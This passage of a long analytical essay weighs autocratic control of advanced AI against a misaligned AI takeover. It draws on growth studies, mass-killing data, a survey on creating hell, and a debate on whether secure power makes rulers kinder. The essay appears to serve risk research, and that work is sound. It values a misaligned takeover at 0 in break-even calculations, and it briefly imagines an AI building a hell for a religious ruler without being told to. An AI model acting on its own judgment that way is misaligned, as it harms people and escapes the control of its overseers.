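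In three of the seven pairings, a move from democracy to personalist autocracy lowers income by about 1% in the first year. The other four show no significant penalty. Institutionalised autocracies do not differ significantly from democracies in any of the seven. Blattman and colleagues conclude that if autocracy harms growth, the harm comes from personalist regimes. The likely channels are low private investment, poor public services and conflict.

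The support is weaker than a count of three in seven makes it seem, because two of the three pairings use the same measure of personalist rule. Only two of the six measures therefore show a penalty in the main analysis, although a third usually does with other income data. The measures also agree poorly about which regimes are personalist, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.46 between them, compared with 0.73 to 0.92 between different measures of autocracy. Mao's China counts as personalist on some measures and institutionalised on others, which makes it harder to predict the worst regimes from this distinction.

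Knutsen offers partial support from a much longer period. Since 1800, single-party autocracies have grown about 1 percentage point a year faster than personalist ones, and autocracies with well-organised parties have grown faster than those without. But autocracies whose legislatures could constrain the ruler did not grow faster, and neither did those with a broad base of support. Organised parties seem to help growth, but the reason may not be that they constrain the leader.

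Institutionalised autocracies also have much more variable growth than democracies, even though their average growth is nearly the same. A functioning party leadership is a reason to expect better average performance from a rival government, but less of a reason to rule out a disaster. Personalist rule is not always the harshest kind. Venezuela under Hugo Chávez concentrated power in one man but kept some features of democracy.

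### How much of the spread is due to rulers?

A country's measured growth also depends on commodity prices, wars, harvests and errors in the statistics. These aren't evidence of how differently two autocrats would use advanced AI, so we want to know how much of the spread in growth comes from the rulers.

We cannot simply compare growth under successive leaders, because slumps cause leaders to fall. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) therefore study 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, deaths whose timing had nothing to do with the economy. They compare average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after it, and test whether the change was larger than usual for that country.

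Jones and Olken found that the variance of changes in economic growth was 31% higher than normal when a leader died in office. From this they estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, or 2.1 points if the leader is an autocrat. They detect no effect for democratic leaders. Autocrats had the most influence where there were no political parties or legislature. In Mozambique, for example, the economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in 1986.

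Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, is more sceptical. In data on leaders since the 1950s, growth under the same autocrat varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, while the standard deviation of average growth across autocrats is only 3.3 points. Even the 3.3 overstates how much leaders differ, because averages over a few noisy years vary by chance. When Easterly simulated a world in which leaders had no effect, their averages still had a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

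These results conflict less than they seem to. Subtracting the simulated variance from the actual variance leaves differences between autocrats with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which is in the same range as the estimates from leaders' deaths. The same subtraction leaves 1.1 points for democratic leaders, so democratic leaders may matter too. But the comparison between the two groups depends heavily on the dataset. In smaller samples covering the same years for every country, autocrats range from slightly less varied than democratic leaders to nearly three times as varied.

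Permanently good and bad systems don't explain much of the spread either, since lasting differences between countries account for only about a tenth of the variation in growth under autocracy. Easterly thinks the best of the usual explanations is that mature democracies cushion outside shocks. Even that is uncertain, because autocracies are also more likely to be poor, depend on commodity exports, have civil wars and keep bad statistics. Once Easterly allows for such factors, autocracy no longer reliably predicts variable growth.

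It is also very hard to tell which leaders are good for growth. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimates the contributions of 650 leaders and can distinguish only about 45 of them from zero. If luck moves growth by 5 percentage points in a typical year, a leader's average over seven years will be off by about 1.9 points, more than the 1.5 points by which leaders typically differ. The paper's best estimate of a leader's contribution is therefore only about a sixth of what the raw growth figures suggest. The journal version (Easterly and Pennings, 2025) uses a more robust method and reaches much the same conclusion.

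Rulers therefore probably differ enough to double or halve a country's income over a long reign, but the raw growth figures make the differences look larger than they are. An analyst can learn little from a country's growth about whether its autocrat would use power well.

### Mass killing

The differences in mass killing are much larger. A dataset that leaves out accidental famines and pandemics lists 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people through war, massacre or other deliberate violence. Together they killed 266 million people. The ten deadliest killed 181 million (68%), an average of 18 million each, while the other 106 averaged 0.8 million.

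Most autocracies never appear on such a list, so the median autocracy contributed none of these deaths. Someone who judged autocracies by the typical case would therefore overlook all of them.

The dataset also classifies the killers by regime type and motive. Its definition of a fanatical motive is close to the one used here.

| Who did the killing | Deaths | Compilers' percentage | Percentage of 266 million |
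|---|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% | 58% |
| Other autocracies | 76 million | 30% | 29% |
| Fanatical actors of any kind | 174 million | 69% | 65% |
| Non-fanatical actors | 40 million | 16% | 15% |

Democracies account for less than 3% of the deaths, and rebels and other groups without a state account for most of the remainder. The compilers' percentages imply a total of 250 to 255 million deaths rather than 266 million, but using the larger total changes none of the percentages by more than four points.

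The two classifications overlap heavily. Regimes that were both totalitarian and fanatical killed 138 million people, more than half of the total. Totalitarian regimes without a clearly fanatical motive killed about 15 million, and fanatical actors outside totalitarian regimes killed about 36 million.

These are shares of deaths, and to judge how dangerous each kind of regime is, we also need to know how common each kind was. Suppose, for illustration, that totalitarian regimes made up a tenth of all country-years under autocracy. A year of totalitarian rule would then have been 18 times as deadly, on average, as a year under another autocracy. If they made up a third, it would have been about four times as deadly. Population also matters, because the Soviet Union and China were enormous countries, and a government that rules hundreds of millions of people can kill millions even if it kills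 only a small share of them.

### How much can 116 events tell us?

If deaths follow the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution described in the previous section, with exponent α, the worst fraction *q* of events accounts for a share *q*^(1 − 1/α) of all deaths. The worst 10 of the 116 events (*q* ≈ 0.086) account for 68% of deaths, which gives an exponent of about 1.2. At that exponent, the mean death toll is six times the minimum and the median is 1.8 times the minimum.

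A second calculation shows why this is an illustration and not an estimate. The average event in the dataset killed 2.3 million people, 23 times the minimum of 100,000. A Pareto distribution with that average would have an exponent of about 1.05. If the deaths closely followed a Pareto distribution, the two methods should roughly agree, but one implies a mean nearly four times as high as the other.

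Even a perfect fit would leave a lot of uncertainty. If the true exponent were 1.2, the standard estimate from 116 events would have a standard error of about 0.11. The plausible range would run from just below 1, where the mean is infinite unless something limits the harm, to about 1.4, where the mean is 3.5 times the minimum. The events also influenced one another. The First World War helped bring the Bolsheviks to power in Russia and, later, the Nazis in Germany, so the record provides less evidence than 116 independent events would.

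The worst event so far is also a poor guide to the worst possible one. If future events come from the same distribution as past ones, the next has a 1 in 117 chance of setting a new record, and there is an even chance that the next 116 will include one. With an exponent of 1.2, the median new record would be 1.8 times as deadly as the old one, and the mean would be six times as deadly, ignoring the limit set by the world's population. This difficulty led Cirillo and Taleb to allow for wars larger than any on record.

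### Disputes about the count

Estimates of historical death tolls can be wrong by millions. The compilers call the toll of the Dungan Revolt, a 19th-century rebellion in China, especially uncertain. But errors of this size would still leave most of the deaths in the ten worst events. If the dataset lists twice the true toll for one average event among those ten, their true share is 67% instead of 68%. If it lists twice the true toll for all ten, their share is still just over half.

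How events are grouped matters somewhat more. The compilers split the Second World War into three events and acknowledge that they could have treated it as one. Merging events can never lower the share of the ten worst, but splitting them can. Dividing each great war into separate campaigns would make the tail much thinner. The regime is the natural unit here because we are asking how much harm one autocrat can do. Counting by regime would combine all the deaths caused by Hitler's government and would probably make the record look more concentrated.

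The labels are harder to defend, and even the type of regime can be debatable. Leopold II was a constitutional monarch in Belgium but an absolute ruler in the Congo, where his Free State was responsible for one of the ten worst atrocities. Motives are even more debatable. The compilers judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst events, all except Leopold's Congo and the First World War, but they accept that economic crises, power struggles and leaders' personalities also contributed. A classification that assigns an event's whole death toll to fanatical actors may blame fanaticism for deaths that these other causes would have produced anyway.

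People may also call a regime totalitarian or fanatical in hindsight, partly because it killed so many. But the compilers point out that the warning signs came before the killing. Hitler set out his racial theories in *Mein Kampf* years before taking power, and Lenin was calling for a war of extermination in 1906. So the label does not depend entirely on the killing. To know how well these signs predict mass murder, we would also need to know how many people with similar views took power and killed far fewer.

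The compilers' most consequential choice is to leave out accidental famines. They do so because deliberate killing reveals what rulers want, and what powerful people want will matter more as technology gives them more control over events. That rule is sensible for predicting how a ruler would use AI, but poor for measuring how much harm autocracies have done, because their policies can kill people whom nobody meant to kill. The famine during China's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions, so classifying those deaths as accidental, reckless or deliberate can change the results considerably.

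### Ideology or unchecked power?

One critic rejects the emphasis on fanaticism. The critic considers the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism the worst atrocities in history, and thinks they happened because one side was vastly stronger. The Mongols fought extremely effectively and wanted an empire. They tolerated other religions and did not need to believe that their victims were evil. The critic accepts that ideology explains some self-destructive episodes, such as Stalin's Great Purge, but thinks wars of conquest have happened throughout history, with ideology only sometimes involved.

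The 1800 starting date strengthens this objection. It excludes the Mongol conquests, most of the European conquest of the Americas, and most of the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, each of which killed more than 15 million people. Greed and conquest would probably account for a larger share of the deaths in a longer record.

One of the compilers replied that an imbalance of power often prevents war because the weaker side submits or loses quickly. For example, wars between states were rare from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States was overwhelmingly dominant. The compiler thinks the outcome depends on the dominant party's values, and that a conqueror who only wants an empire has no reason to inflict suffering for its own sake and may be willing to compromise.

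The reply works better for wars between states than for the critic's own examples. The people of the Congo were too weak to resist, and Leopold's agents worked them to death for rubber without needing to hate them. But unchecked power cannot be a sufficient explanation, because many rulers have had it without committing mass murder. The critic's later argument seems stronger: even a benevolent ruler's values may change, so people are safe only if they keep some power of their own.

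Both sides agree that a few autocracies account for most of the deaths, but they disagree about which future rulers to fear. An indifferent or greedy autocrat belongs with the milder cases if fanaticism is the main cause of mass killing, but may belong with the deadliest if unchecked power is enough to cause it.

### Harm that death tolls miss

Absolute death tolls understate the severity of regimes in small countries. The Khmer Rouge killed roughly a fifth to a quarter of Cambodia's population in less than four years, but the total was around two million people, a small fraction of the average for the ten worst events. A government that killed a similar share of the population of a large country, or of the world, would rank among the worst by death toll.

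Death tolls also leave out the suffering of people who survive. North Korea's government has been responsible for a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, which would put it near the bottom of a list of 116 events. But it rules 26 million people, nearly half of them malnourished. It denies them freedom of movement and information, and sends people it considers disloyal to camps where guards use torture and forced labour. South Koreans, who shared a country with them until the mid-20th century, are now more than 20 times as rich and far freer. Few comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of a regime, although the two halves also had different allies and trading partners.

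A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the regime killed 300,000 people over thirty years and each of them lost 40 years of life, for a total of 12 million years. Suppose also that living under the regime made each year a tenth less valuable for the other 26 million people. Over thirty years, that loss equals 78 million years of life, more than six times the loss from the killings. The one-tenth figure is invented, and it is low for people in prison camps.

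The omission is especially serious on the scale used here, where an empty future is worth 0. Killing people removes whatever good or bad their lives would have contained, so killing everyone brings the future's value to 0. A regime can push that value far below 0 only by keeping many people alive in misery, and a ranking by deaths would place such a regime among the milder ones.

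## How bad could the worst regime be once it has advanced AI?

Past dictatorships have kept millions of people alive in misery, but only for years or decades. The most direct route to a future worth −1,000 combines a ruler who wants people to suffer, AI that makes suffering easy to inflict, far more victims than there are people today, and a regime that never ends.

### Beyond historical cruelty

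Most rulers who tortured people wanted something from it, such as confessions, labour or obedience, and had less reason to continue once they got it. A ruler who values an enemy's suffering for its own sake has no reason to stop. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay by David Althaus and colleagues, suggests that this motive was already present in the Nazi camps, the Gulag and the Khmer Rouge's Tuol Sleng prison, because the cruelty there often seemed to exceed what deterrence or interrogation required. This is plausible but uncertain, since poor supervision of guards could also explain the excess cruelty.

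Rulers with this motive still depended on other people. Camps need guards, who cost money, talk to outsiders and sometimes refuse orders. Prisoners also eventually die. Obedient AI could run a prison without human staff and might keep the prisoners alive indefinitely. It would also put the ruler at a distance from the victims, so ordering a punishment might take almost no resolve. The crew of the *Enola Gay*, who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, probably could not have killed the city's inhabitants by hand.

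The number of victims could also grow enormously if computer programs can have experiences. Such a program, called a digital mind, might be designed from scratch or be a whole brain emulation, which copies a particular person's brain in software. Nobody knows whether programs can feel anything. If they can, a ruler could copy one prisoner a billion times, and only the supply of computers would limit the number of victims.

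Digital minds could suffer on this scale even under a ruler who bears them no ill will. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* compares future catastrophes with factory farming. People have killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat every year since 1970, and were killing about 70 billion a year by 2020, without wanting the animals to suffer. A regime might likewise mistreat digital minds because doing so was profitable.

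The worst regimes of the past ended or became milder when their rulers died or foreign armies invaded. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed Hitler and the Khmer Rouge. None of them fell to a popular uprising. A ruler with advanced AI might avoid both death and invasion. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) describes a scenario in which Hitler or Stalin has obedient AI and can become immortal by uploading his mind to a computer. If he controlled the whole world, nobody would be left to restrain him.

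These factors multiply, and a rough calculation shows what it would take to reach the values used earlier. Suppose a regime's future has as many inhabitants as the best attainable one and would be worth 30 if it tormented nobody. If it torments a share *f* of the inhabitants, and a life of torment is *k* times as bad as a life in the best future is good, its value is

30(1 − *f*) − 100*fk*.

| Share of inhabitants in torment | Torment 10 times as bad as the best life is good | 100 times as bad | 1,000 times as bad |
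|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29 | 20 | −70 |
| 1% | 20 | −70 | −970 |
| 10% | −73 | −973 | −9,973 |

For a future to be worth about −1,000, a regime would therefore have to torment 10% of people if torment is 100 times as bad as the best life is good, or 1% if it is 1,000 times as bad. Someone who thinks torment is only as bad as the best life is good would value a regime that torments 1% of its subjects at 28.7, only slightly less than one that torments nobody. The same arithmetic applies if several powers divide the future and a fanatical regime rules 1% of the inhabitants and torments all of them.

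Population matters just as much. Suppose the best attainable future would spread through space and have a million times as many inhabitants as Earth. If torment is 100 times as bad as the best life is good, a regime that stayed on Earth and tormented everyone there would be worth only −0.01. Many people will find that absurd, and it follows only if we add up welfare across everyone who might exist. But anyone who adds it up this way must assume digital minds or expansion into space, as well as a monstrous ruler, to get a value like −1,000.

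Some other mechanisms are more speculative. In the French Revolution's Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution, people competed to prove their loyalty by demanding harsher treatment for an ever wider circle of suspects. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* raises the possibility that a regime could keep finding new enemies this way forever, but calls it "far-fetched". The process also depends on followers competing for influence, and a ruler with obedient AI can do without them. Another possibility is that an AI too eager to please a religious ruler would build a hell without being told to, in order to make scripture come true.

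### Sadists and sincere punishers

A ruler might want people to suffer because he enjoys it or because he thinks they deserve it. Althaus and Baumann focus mainly on enjoyment. They count sadism as one of four "dark" personality traits, along with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own gain). Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and had their deaths filmed. His minister Albert Speer said Hitler loved the film and watched it repeatedly. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and made their loved ones watch.

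Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that these diagnoses are uncertain, because the subjects are dead and historians may notice such traits more readily in leaders who did great harm. But the anecdotes are hard to explain as strategy alone, since Hitler, for example, gained nothing politically by watching the film again.

A sincere punisher may get no pleasure from suffering, but believe that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer, a view called retributivism. Most people are retributivists to some extent, but they want limited punishments for a fairly small number of serious offenders. A fanatic can abandon both limits by treating everyone who disagrees as guilty and no punishment as sufficient.

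The sincere punisher may be more dangerous at scale than the sadist, though the sadist is probably worse to meet in person. A sadist can watch only so many people suffer, and might accept wealth or entertainment instead. A doctrine that every unbeliever deserves torment requires more torment the more unbelievers there are, and its followers may see any compromise as betrayal. The sadist is also more likely to want to change, since fanatics usually approve of their own values. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* points out that some people with cruel urges would get rid of them if they could, though others see empathy as weakness.

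The two motives often go together, since an ideology can give a sadist victims and a clear conscience. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* uses "sadism" for both, defining it as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, whether or not it gives anyone pleasure. That definition makes sense for estimating how much suffering a ruler would cause, but it hides how differently rulers with each motive might respond to bargaining or new information.

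### How many people would create a hell?

According to the same essay, it is very unlikely, by default, that anyone would deliberately create suffering on an astronomical scale. The researchers who compiled the list of mass killings in the previous section also used to find the idea extremely far-fetched. They became less sure after surveying 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

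The main question asked participants how far they agreed that, if there were no hell, or no longer one, humans should make one in which every evil person would suffer extremely and without end. Two others asked whether the world should have "a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever", and whether the participant would create one if they could. Participants answered on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted the top three points as agreement.

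Because people often agree with alarming statements without thinking, the researchers checked for consistency with two more questions. They asked participants how long the most evil people should experience unbearable pain, with eleven options from "Not at all" to "Forever", and what proportion of the world's people deserve unbearable pain forever. They called a participant "consistent and concerning" only if the participant agreed with the original statement, chose "Forever", and put the proportion at 1% or more.

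| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

The figures cover only 1,084 participants, about a third of the original sample. The researchers excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, or gave an implausible age. An earlier question had asked what proportion of people deserve extremely happy lives, and as a consistency check the researchers also excluded anyone whose answers to the two questions about proportions added up to more than 110%. A stricter sample of 748 people, who also had to be fluent in the survey's language and write thoughtful comments, gave similar but slightly less punitive results.

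One reader objected that careless answers might still explain the findings. Many more Chinese than American or British participants had failed the checks, so the Chinese participants who remained were probably less careful too. One of the researchers correctly replied that someone clicking at random would rarely meet all three criteria. A random clicker has a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing and a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "Forever", so even if nearly all of them put the slider above 1%, only about 4% would qualify.

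The researcher also said that the results barely changed when the sample included everyone who had reached the questions. This is only partly reassuring. If most of the excluded participants had been clicking at random, adding them should have pulled the percentages down towards 4%, so they must have been doing something else. They may have been sincere, or they may have tended to agree with everything and pick the last option, which would inflate the result. The consistency test catches some people with that habit, because anyone who drags both sliders to the far right gives proportions that add up to 200%.

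A more serious problem is that participants can pay attention and still give answers they don't mean, which no attention check can detect. The researchers suspect that some participants read the question as "Evil people: Yay or boo?" and answered "very boo!"

The differences between countries are weaker evidence than the overall result. British and American participants came mainly through one online recruitment service and the others through another, which may account for some of the gap. Pakistan looks moderate only because its answers were so inconsistent. There, 51% agreed with creating hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% met the 1% threshold as well. Just 13% of the Pakistani sample had passed the filters in the first place. The final sample averages about 180 people per country, and at that size a result of 20% has a margin of error of roughly six points, even before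 allowing for unrepresentative recruitment.

Even so, more than half of the filtered participants said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said at least 7%. Support for creating hell correlated modestly with sadism (0.25) and with several attitudes typical of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37), as one would expect if some of the answers were sincere.

None of this shows how likely a ruler is to build a hell. The participants were members of the public answering a hypothetical question, with nothing at stake and no chance to see a victim, hear an objection or change their minds. The behaviour of past rulers is a partial check. Many could have kept their enemies alive and in pain for decades, but most seem to have been content to execute, exile or imprison them. Religious belief does not clearly make hell-building more likely either. *Long-term risks from ideological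 fanaticism* reports no known case of a serious theologian advocating it, and most believers would consider it blasphemous for humans to take over divine punishment.

The survey makes it harder to dismiss the wish as something almost nobody could have. Discussing the answers with respondents and seeing how many withdrew their support after a few questions would be more informative. Until someone does that, it would be a mistake to use 10% or 20% as the probability of the worst regime.

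### The case that secure power makes rulers kinder

In a 2026 debate about who should control superintelligent AI, one participant argued that most rulers would use it well. According to this optimist, past rulers mostly caused suffering because they wanted something or because they were incompetent. Leopold II wanted rubber and American settlers wanted land. Russian nobles treated their serfs worst when they faced financial ruin themselves, and were seldom cruel for pleasure. (The optimist admits to having learned about serfdom entirely by asking AI models.)

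Dictatorships do some of their harm through incompetence. Mao's officials, for example, caused a famine that nobody wanted. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that output collapsed in later years. Subordinates tell dictators what they want to hear, but an honest superintelligence would tell them the truth. It would also produce such abundance that a ruler would have no economic reason to exploit anyone.

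Much of the harm done by dictatorships was surely a means to an end or a mistake. But the optimist also suggests that famines under dictatorships killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, which is hard to reconcile with the historical record. Autocracies have killed more than 200 million people through deliberate violence since 1800, so the ratio could hold only if we attributed nearly all of those deaths to greed, fear or strategy rather than malice.

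The optimist next argues that secure power "probably purifies". Dictators have always had to fear death, overthrow and the torture of their families, and the optimist thinks this fear and the struggle for power made them worse. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear. Most people wish others at least slightly more good than harm, and such a ruler could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Over decades or centuries, the ruler would also hear criticism and could ask the AI whether the critics were right. The optimist puts the probability of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%.

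The remaining 1–10% is the chance of a truly horrible ruler. The optimist agrees that such a person would produce an s-risk, and that reflection might only make their values more consistently horrible. The estimate is for the people most likely to gain control of advanced AI, and the optimist calls it highly uncertain. The optimist is also mainly arguing against giving everyone AI powerful enough to take over the world, and would rather nobody built such AI until we understand it better.

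A person could accept everything the optimist says about ordinary rulers and still prefer a misaligned takeover, because even a 1–10% chance of the worst regime can outweigh the good the other rulers would do. Suppose the other rulers would produce futures worth 80 on average, as the optimist hopes, and a misaligned takeover is worth 0. If the worst regime is worth −1,000, autocratic control is worth 69 when that regime has a 1% chance and −28 when it has a 10% chance. The break-even probability, at which autocratic control is as good as a misaligned takeover, is 80/1,080, or 7.4%. If the worst regime is worth −10,000, the break-even probability is 0.8%, so autocratic control is worse than a misaligned takeover across the optimist's whole range.

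### Replies to the optimist

The other debater thinks how much power a ruler has matters more than how secure it is. Leopold had absolute power only over the Congolese, and he treated them far worse than he treated Belgians. American settlers did not need Native Americans for anything, and that did not protect them, which weakens the optimist's possible reply that Leopold was cruel because he needed Congolese labour. A ruler with unlimited resources might also prefer newly created beings to imperfect existing humans, or remake people to fit his ideology.

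The debaters also disagree about whether generosity depends on its cost. The optimist's opponent points out that rich societies could easily prevent much homelessness and don't. It is unclear why people who neglect others when helping is cheap would stop when it becomes cheaper. The optimist answers that even 1% of a vastly larger economy would make everyone richer than they have ever been. That depends on the ruler having no serious rivals, because if several rulers compete, those who spend the least on their subjects may win.

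These objections make neglect, displacement and indoctrination seem more likely, but they are much weaker evidence that a ruler would deliberately keep people in agony. They are reasons to lower the value of a typical autocracy, perhaps to 30 or below, but not to expect a regime worth −1,000. The exception is neglect of digital minds, which could cause enormous suffering without malice. The optimist includes this risk, noting that a basically good ruler might never recognise that AI systems can suffer.

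A commenter on the debate disputed the idea that comfort improves people, arguing that it makes them complacent and that moral progress often comes from hardship and unwelcome events. A three-year-old who got everything they asked for would probably not grow up to be wise, and an adult might not do much better. The AI's outlook would matter too, because the AI could guide the ruler towards Confucianism or Scientology as easily as towards concern for everyone's welfare.

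The optimist seems to assume that a ruler with unlimited time will sooner or later ask for help in becoming a better person. The commenter replies that the ruler might first ask for some other change to his own mind that leaves him never wanting to improve. If the daily chance of a request that leads to moral growth is *a*, and the daily chance of one that rules it out is *b*, growth comes first with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the two are equally likely, the ruler has only a 50% chance of improving, even if he lives forever.

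The optimist replies that rulers need not improve. They only have to wish people slightly more good than harm and tell the AI to make life better. This argument is stronger than the one about purification because it relies on values people already have. But the optimist has now dropped the claim that secure power would reform a bad ruler, so the argument does not rule out the worst cases.

Another commenter observed that many people are already physically safe and still worry about what others think of them. So a dictator might control culture to protect his reputation. The optimist concedes that status would still matter, but thinks worrying about it is much less stressful than fearing torture, and that the easiest way to win admiration is to treat people well. Althaus agrees in a separate discussion that competition for status could become more common as scarcity declines. Abundance cannot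 satisfy everyone's desire for status, because one person can gain rank only if another loses it. A ruler who is already at the top has little status left to gain, but may still want to humiliate anyone who refuses to admire him.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, is more sceptical about bad rulers. In an interview quoted in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, he sees no reason to assume that a head of state with very bad values would become nice once wealthy, powerful or transhuman.

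### Would reflection moderate a fanatic?

Some AI researchers hope to build AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more and thought more carefully. Philosophers call this preference idealisation. If it worked on fanatics, even the worst rulers might produce decent futures.

Fanatical ideologies usually depend on factual mistakes, which gives some reason for hope. The Nazis believed in a Jewish conspiracy and a hierarchy of races, and someone who gave up those beliefs would lose most of the supposed justification for genocide. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* accepts that many fanatics can reform.

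According to the essay, however, idealisation probably would not reliably reform them. A fanatic asked to become the person he wishes he were may become more devout and less willing to compromise. He may also deny that learning more should change his beliefs, since he thinks he already has the truth from an infallible source. And an AI that cared about his happiness might not tell him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities.

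Fanatics have often tried to change the world to fit their beliefs. Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently did so partly to make biblical predictions come true. Advanced AI would make this much easier. In the past, some believers had second thoughts when a prophecy failed or their movement lost a war, but a ruler with enough power could make the prophecy come true.

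The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once suggested, more hopefully, that a terrorist group able to build an aligned superintelligence might need so much humility and moral caution to succeed that it would choose to include everyone's values, not just its own. But a group could steal the technology or adapt methods others had developed. The Nazis built advanced rockets and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons, and neither regime became noticeably humbler.

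A fanatic's intent-aligned AI would idealise his preferences only if he asked it to, and he could stop the process if he disliked where it was going. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests appealing to his certainty by arguing that if he is right, learning more can only vindicate him. Some fanatics might accept that argument. But it would be hard to design a process that keeps him from simply fitting each new fact into what he already believes, and to get him to commit to it before he sees the result.

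## Which autocracies belong in the calculation?

A fanatic with obedient AI might produce one of the worst futures, so the expected value of autocratic control depends on how likely such a ruler is. One could estimate that likelihood from the share of autocracies that were fanatical, but that share could be 3%, 14% or 36%, depending on which autocracies one includes and how one counts them.

### One case, many classes

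A reference class is the set of cases from which we estimate a probability. Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that we can classify the same event in several ways, and that its probability can change with the classification.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a puzzle about a rodeo. A thousand people attend, but only ten have paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts there have paid, as have two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout there. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we treat him just as a member of the crowd, 33% if we treat him as a Canadian and 10% if we treat him as a former scout. All three figures are exact, so the only question is which applies to Alfred.

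(With these particular numbers, one can actually prove that Alfred paid. Only one person who paid was not a scout, so at least one of the two paying Canadians was a scout, and Alfred is the only candidate. If an eleventh person had paid, the proof would fail and the puzzle would return.)

Choosing the most specific class available doesn't settle which autocracies to count. A life insurer estimating Alice's chance of dying this year has no past customers exactly like her. It has to include people who differ from her, perhaps in age, weight or medical history, and its estimate depends on which differences it allows. The problem is worse when predicting how a dictator with superintelligent AI would rule, because no past ruler has closely resembled one.

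Defining a probability as a personal degree of belief, or credence, doesn't solve the problem either. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that this leaves open which facts ought to shape the belief. Hájek proposes that every probability is relative to some condition. On this view, the probability that the next dictator will be a fanatic is always relative to a condition, such as that he leads a great power or that he overthrew a democracy. We then no longer have to ask which probability is the true one, but Hájek concedes that we still have to decide which to act on.

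Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when people make many predictions of the same kind. If a hospital has two statistical models that disagree about which patients will be readmitted, it can check what happened to the patients in dispute and use the results to correct at least one model. Nobody can do this for a single prediction, and an autocrat can gain permanent control of the world only once. The method might still help with smaller questions, such as which ordinary autocrats will start killing their own citizens, because there are enough ordinary autocrats to check.

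### Five candidate classes

| Class | Number of cases | What it captures | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| All autocracies since 1800 | Hundreds | The widest range of rulers, including the rare extremes | Unclear, because many were monarchies that governed little of daily life |
| Autocracies since 1945 | Also hundreds | Modern states with mass media, secret police and nuclear weapons | Too mild, because it leaves out Hitler and most of Stalin's rule |
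| Great-power autocracies | About 11 since 1800 | Regimes able to compete for the most advanced technology | Probably too harsh, because a few linked disasters dominate it |
| Today's autocracies | 61 to 92, depending on the index | Regimes that may be in power when advanced AI arrives | Too mild if one of them changes for the worse |
| Leaders who seize power inside a democracy | Five in one recent list | How a dictator might arise in the country that leads in AI | Too mild, because recent cases still had to win elections |

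The two historical classes have the most data, but most of the regimes in them could never have competed for advanced AI. Starting in 1945 makes the states more like modern ones and keeps Mao and the Khmer Rouge. But it leaves out Hitler, so someone who chose that date would conclude that no industrialised great power had ever put a man like him in charge.

Great powers are more relevant, but there are so few that the result depends on how one counts. A rough list since 1800 has eleven regimes: Napoleonic France, the French Second Empire, tsarist Russia, the Soviet Union, Putin's Russia, Prussia and the later German Empire (counted as one), Nazi Germany, Austria, imperial Japan, Fascist Italy and communist China. Four of the eleven (36%) had a fanatical period: the Soviet Union under Lenin and Stalin, Nazi Germany, Japan from 1931 to 1945, and China under Mao. But those periods total only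 about 90 (14%) of the roughly 650 years that the eleven regimes lasted. Historians could easily dispute several entries. The four cases are not independent either, because they all began within about thirty years of each other and the two world wars connect them.

One reason to base the calculation on today's autocracies is that they are the actual candidates for controlling AI. They also tend to remain autocracies. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company, has rated countries' political systems for nearly twenty years. Its *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) reports that only seven countries that started out authoritarian have risen even to the next category, "hybrid regimes", in that time. But a country can stay authoritarian while becoming far more or less cruel. A similar survey in 1942 would have found fanatical regimes ruling most of Europe and much of Asia.

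Leaders who seize power inside a democracy matter because the leading AI companies are American. *Report Paints a Sobering Picture for the Future of Democracy*, an article in the student newspaper The Caravel, summarises recent data on countries that have become less democratic. Of the ten most prominent cases of one type, eight began as democracies, and five of those were autocracies by 2024: Hungary, India, Mauritius, Nicaragua and Serbia. None of the five has a fanatical government, as the term is used here. But even if one in twenty leaders of this kind were fanatical, a group of five would have a 77% chance of including none. Hitler also belongs in this class, since he took office legally and then destroyed German democracy.

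Most such leaders also needed courts, soldiers and voters to go along with them, at least at first, but a small group with obedient AI might not need them to. In the comments on Tomás B.'s *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025), a forum post about whether Chinese or American control of human-level AI would be worse, one participant argues that whoever controlled superintelligence in a democracy would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, which would undermine its checks and balances. If so, the character of the people in charge of the AI project would matter more than the record of elected strongmen.

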